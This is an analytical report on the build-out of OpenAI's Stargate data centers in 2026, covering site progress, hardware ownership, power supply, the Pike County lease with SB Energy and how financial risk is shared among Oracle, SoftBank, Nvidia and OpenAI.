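In its April 2026 survey, Epoch AI inferred from 2025 announcements that SoftBank would own the hardware at Milam County and Lordstown and that Oracle would own it everywhere else. The inference is sound for Oracle's sites, since Oracle already owned the chips at Abilene and sold OpenAI the same service elsewhere. It was also reasonable for SoftBank's sites at the time, because Goto had told investors in August 2025 that he expected Stargate to handle everything, including the chips.

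The January lease gave OpenAI a different role. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed SoftBank as the owner of the chips at the Milam County site, but it cited only three sources and described two of them as evidence for the site's capacity and completion date. SB Energy published its prospectus several weeks later.

That prospectus names OpenAI as the customer at Milam County and SoftBank as the customer only at Cosmos, according to the passages Haaland quotes. A similar passage reproduced in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* adds that both are customers "through their affiliates". According to Quartr's summary of the company's November filing, SB Energy delivers the infrastructure "through the rack, while customers provide servers and semiconductors". If Milam County follows this model, OpenAI or one of its affiliates will supply the chips.

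This evidence is only suggestive. Quartr's summary is machine-generated, and the sentence describes SB Energy's business in general, not the Milam County lease. OpenAI could also provide the servers without owning them, by renting them from an investment fund, a chip company or even SoftBank. The servers' owner is unconfirmed, but OpenAI, or a company that finances chips on its behalf, now seems more likely than SoftBank.

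### What Lordstown is

According to Epoch AI, Lordstown is primarily a factory for AI servers and data center equipment, which SoftBank runs as a joint venture with the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn. In September 2025 the partners had described it as a data center site. They said SoftBank had broken ground there on "an advanced data center design", which they expected to be operational in 2026.

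Epoch AI estimates that the data center planned for Lordstown will have a capacity of at most 0.3 GW, which is what remains of SoftBank's 1.5 GW after subtracting Milam County's 1.2 GW. It would probably draw power from the grid, because the Foxconn plant already has a substation. Quartr's summary of SB Energy's November 2026 filing does not list Lordstown among the data centers, so another part of SoftBank is presumably responsible for the site.

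The factory could supply equipment to other Stargate campuses, but making servers does not in itself give OpenAI computing power. Milam County was to provide at least four-fifths of the capacity from SoftBank's two sites.

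## February to December 2026: how the Oracle and SoftBank sites have fared

In April 2026, Abilene was the only one of Stargate's seven US sites with any computers running. The other six were still in the early stages of construction. Epoch AI's satellite survey, published on April 17, put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW. Six days later, Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW because Oracle had just posted that 200 MW were operational, a figure that excludes cooling and other loads.

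| Site | Partner | Construction began | Progress in the April survey, as corrected | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Spring 2024 | Two of eight buildings running | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Summer 2025 | Roofing on the first of ten buildings | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Late 2025 | Foundations | Late 2028 |
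| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | Early 2026 | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | Late 2025 | Foundations of the first building | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | Summer 2025 | Steel frame and roofing of the first building | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Late 2025 | Some cleared land | Unknown |

### Abilene and the dropped expansion

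Oracle brought most of Abilene into use over the next five months. On the September 10 earnings call, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Those six buildings had 618 MW of IT power, three-quarters of the campus's 824 MW. That total corresponds to the 1.2 GW of facility power usually given for the site.

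Oracle has not confirmed that the last two buildings are finished. Epoch AI lists all eight as running from November 1, but that date is an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 began running seven months later, in April, and added the same seven months to March for Building 8. Elsewhere in the same timeline, it puts the start of Building 3 in late May, which would move Building 8 to the second half of November. Either date would meet Crusoe's goal of completing the campus by the end of the year.

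With all eight buildings running, Abilene would have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion, less than the $40 billion Oracle reportedly planned to spend on the chips alone, so either one of the figures is wrong or Oracle spent less than planned.

OpenAI had once planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion. Oracle disputed the report, and Bloomberg clarified that the companies' 4.5 GW contract still stood. Later evidence supports the report that the expansion was dropped. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI had pulled out and decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft partnered with Crusoe to take over the adjacent 900 MW site.

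Oracle kept its 4.5 GW contract with OpenAI because that capacity did not depend on the Abilene expansion. But it lost the chance to expand its only working Stargate campus, and its remaining growth with OpenAI depended on four sites still under construction.

### Project Jupiter and the force majeure notice

The largest of those four is Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with a planned capacity of 2.2 GW. Its main difficulty has been power. The project originally planned to generate electricity on site from natural gas, using two small private grids. This avoids the long wait for a public grid connection but requires the campus to have its own fuel supply. The project later switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, which produce electricity through a chemical reaction without combustion. Its proposed pipeline route was also refused.

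In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data center a force majeure notice, which claims that events beyond the sender's control excuse it from an obligation. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the notice to energy delays. Bloomberg's sources said Oracle was not trying to leave the campus, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Oracle скажиться на форс-мажорні обставини щодо свого центру обробки даних Stargate* (Сизов, 2026). The notice would instead let Oracle postpone payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening date.

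Oracle needs this protection because it relies on OpenAI's payments to cover its rent. If the buildings were ready but had no electricity, Oracle might owe rent but would have no computing to sell. Postponing the rent would move some of that loss to the landlord. Oracle's reported agreement to share overruns with OpenAI would not do this, because it does not bind the landlord. The lease is private, so it is unclear when the rent starts or whether a shortage of power would count as force majeure.

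A week before news of the notice broke, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that the site would reach its planned computing capacity in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay of a few months could push completion into 2029.

Oracle told CNBC that the project was still on schedule and that it was fully committed to New Mexico, Сизов reported. This is compatible with the notice, since a tenant can expect to open on time and still protect itself against a delay. The asset manager Blue Owl, whose subsidiary received the notice, told CNBC that the notice did not change the project's financial obligations. That is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, because lenders usually depend on rent arriving on time. Blue Owl may have meant that Oracle would still owe the full amount, only later. Blue Owl's involvement suggests that one of its companies is Oracle's landlord in New Mexico,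 just as a venture including Blue Owl funds is Oracle's landlord at Abilene.

### Oracle's other three sites

Oracle's Port Washington campus relies on the public grid, and it too may have to wait for power. Vantage planned to open it in the second half of 2027. By October 2026 regulators had not yet approved the electrical works needed to connect it, and it might miss that date, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), a Russian article that cites The Register and the research firm Aterio.

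In Michigan, the construction company Walbridge broke ground on the $16 billion Saline Township campus in June, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). About 700 union workers were to build it on 250 acres. Satellite images from March already showed foundations, so work had started before the official groundbreaking. The local utility, DTE Energy, will supply all the electricity, and the project will pay for a supporting battery system. Residents have opposed the campus, and Epoch AI counts political opposition among the main risks to Stargate as a whole.

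The Shackelford County site had no computers running when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* was updated on July 8. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building to the tenant in late 2026. Oracle then has to install and test the chips, which Epoch AI estimates took about three months in Abilene's first building. Even if Vantage is on time, the building will probably not be fully running until 2027.

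Sites that open later can use newer chips, which do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects Shackelford County's 1.4 GW of IT power to run the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s, about twice as many per megawatt as at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $53 billion.

### Milam County and Lordstown

SoftBank's most advanced Stargate site is Milam County, where OpenAI signed its lease in January. SB Energy was due to complete the first building on October 15, 2026, according to a record from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The single-story building has four data halls, covers about 549,000 square feet, and has an estimated cost of $470 million. According to the same record, the tenant is not funding it.

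It is not clear whether SB Energy met that date. The state record lists the project only as "registered". In its November 19 filing for a stock market listing, SB Energy still counted Milam County's full capacity as under construction and had no data center in operation, according to Quartr. A building could still have been finished, since a completed shell may stand empty until its servers arrive, but OpenAI was not yet using any computing capacity there. SB Energy expected its first data center rent late in the year from its Cosmos site in Austin, according to the prospectus quoted by Haaland.

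SoftBank's Lordstown site has made less progress, although the company had expected the data center there to operate in 2026. Epoch AI reported that satellite images from February 2026 showed some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction, and that Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

The effect of the ban depends on whether the planned data center counts as a future one. SoftBank could argue that it had already broken ground, but that argument may be weak without permits for the building itself. The ban should not affect the server factory at the site. OpenAI would lose at most 0.3 GW of planned capacity, which is small compared with SoftBank's next project in Ohio.

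### The Pike County lease

In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio, that would be larger than all five of Oracle's Stargate sites combined. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) gives the main terms:

- The lease runs for 20 years.
- SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, which will have 10 GW of facility power.
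- OpenAI will use 8 GW of IT power.
- Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment.
- Nvidia will provide credit support for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option to extend it to the other 3.75 GW.

The PORTS-Pike campus is at a former uranium enrichment site and is expected to take six years to build, according to Shillcock (2026) in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*. Latitude Media (2026) describes the location as federal land, but in a request for help with federal permits, SB Energy said the data centers would be on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the government's property.

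The lease moved the SoftBank sites ahead of Oracle's in planned power. Milam County and Pike County together have 11.2 GW of planned facility power, compared with about 8.1 GW at Oracle's five sites. But by September Oracle had delivered 618 megawatts of IT power to OpenAI, and SoftBank had delivered none.

Pike County will not add to SoftBank's total soon. OpenAI's capacity there is due in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, a newsletter that draws on SB Energy's November filing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations.

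The power supply is even less certain. The plan includes about 9.2 GW of new gas-fired generation, which SB Energy will neither own nor operate. A SoftBank affiliate is to run the plants for a company jointly owned by the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a Japanese state lender. SB Energy disclosed that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building or owning the plants. According to Cape Fear Advisors, nobody had filed an application for the gas pipeline as of November 12.

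A 1.77 GW plant is furthest along in permitting, with state hearings scheduled for December 10 and January 6. A proposed 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November. Latitude Media thought the regional grid probably could not supply the whole campus instead, because the grid is already short of capacity.

SoftBank's commitment to the power equipment has also become less clear. In November it took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from equipment reservations, Cape Fear Advisors reported. But SB Energy said in its filing nine days later that it had access to enough turbine reservations to meet its schedule.

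On November 18 Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for public comment, but it had not yet reached a final agreement with SB Energy. Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return SB Energy would pay the county, schools and other local bodies a total of $1.5 billion if it completed all 17 buildings, but only $120 million of that would be due whether or not any building was operating.

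### Who bears the risk

The Pike County campus has no intermediary like Oracle to pay the rent if OpenAI fails, and SB Energy is too small to fund construction itself. According to Quartr, SB Energy had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September and expected to spend $173 billion on data centers over roughly six years. Nvidia's credit support partly replaces the backing that Oracle's credit provides at other sites.

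Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It would have to pay if OpenAI became insolvent or missed payments and did not make them up. The guarantee takes effect as each part of the lease begins, so it does not cover a building that SB Energy never finishes. It shrinks over 20 years.

SB Energy's figures allow a rough estimate of how much protection the guarantee offers. The company plans to spend $173 billion on 8.8 GW of contracted IT power, including Milam County and Cosmos, or nearly $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first 4.25 GW at Pike County would cost about $84 billion, which is less than the guarantee's maximum. The rent would be much higher. Latitude Media reports that SB Energy expects $430 billion from its data center contracts, and a proportional share for 4.25 GW would be about $208 billion. If OpenAI defaulted early, the guarantee might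 therefore cover the cost of construction but not the lost rent. If Nvidia does not use its option, the remaining 3.75 GW will have no such protection.

| Risk | Oracle campus | Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Construction runs late or over budget | The developer and building owner carry out the work; Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share extra costs | SB Energy, as builder and owner |
| Power arrives late | Depends on the lease; Oracle is seeking to postpone rent in New Mexico | SB Energy may lose rent or its tenant, although it does not control the gas plants |
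| OpenAI stops paying | Oracle still owes the rent | SB Energy and its lenders, with partial cover from Nvidia |
| Chips stand idle or lose value | Oracle, as hardware owner | OpenAI, or whoever finances its chips |

The hardware entries for Pike County and Milam County are inferred from SB Energy's usual model. Nvidia will earn money from the chips whoever owns them, which helps explain why it would guarantee a customer's rent. But the guarantee increases Nvidia's risk, because a failure by OpenAI would both hurt Nvidia's sales and trigger the guarantee.

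According to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can also terminate SB Energy's leases. OpenAI, as tenant, has termination rights tied to construction milestones, so its commitment to 20 years of rent is conditional. SB Energy can terminate if the required credit support does not arrive on time, so it does not have to rely on OpenAI's credit alone.

The timing of SB Energy's stock market listing is also uncertain. Nvidia has paid $1.5 billion for future shares and agreed to buy another $1.5 billion when SB Energy goes public, but the second purchase lapses if it has not closed by May 15, 2027. In October SB Energy was considering waiting until December or the following year to list, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. If it misses the May deadline, it could lose the second $1.5 billion just as work on the first buildings is due to accelerate.
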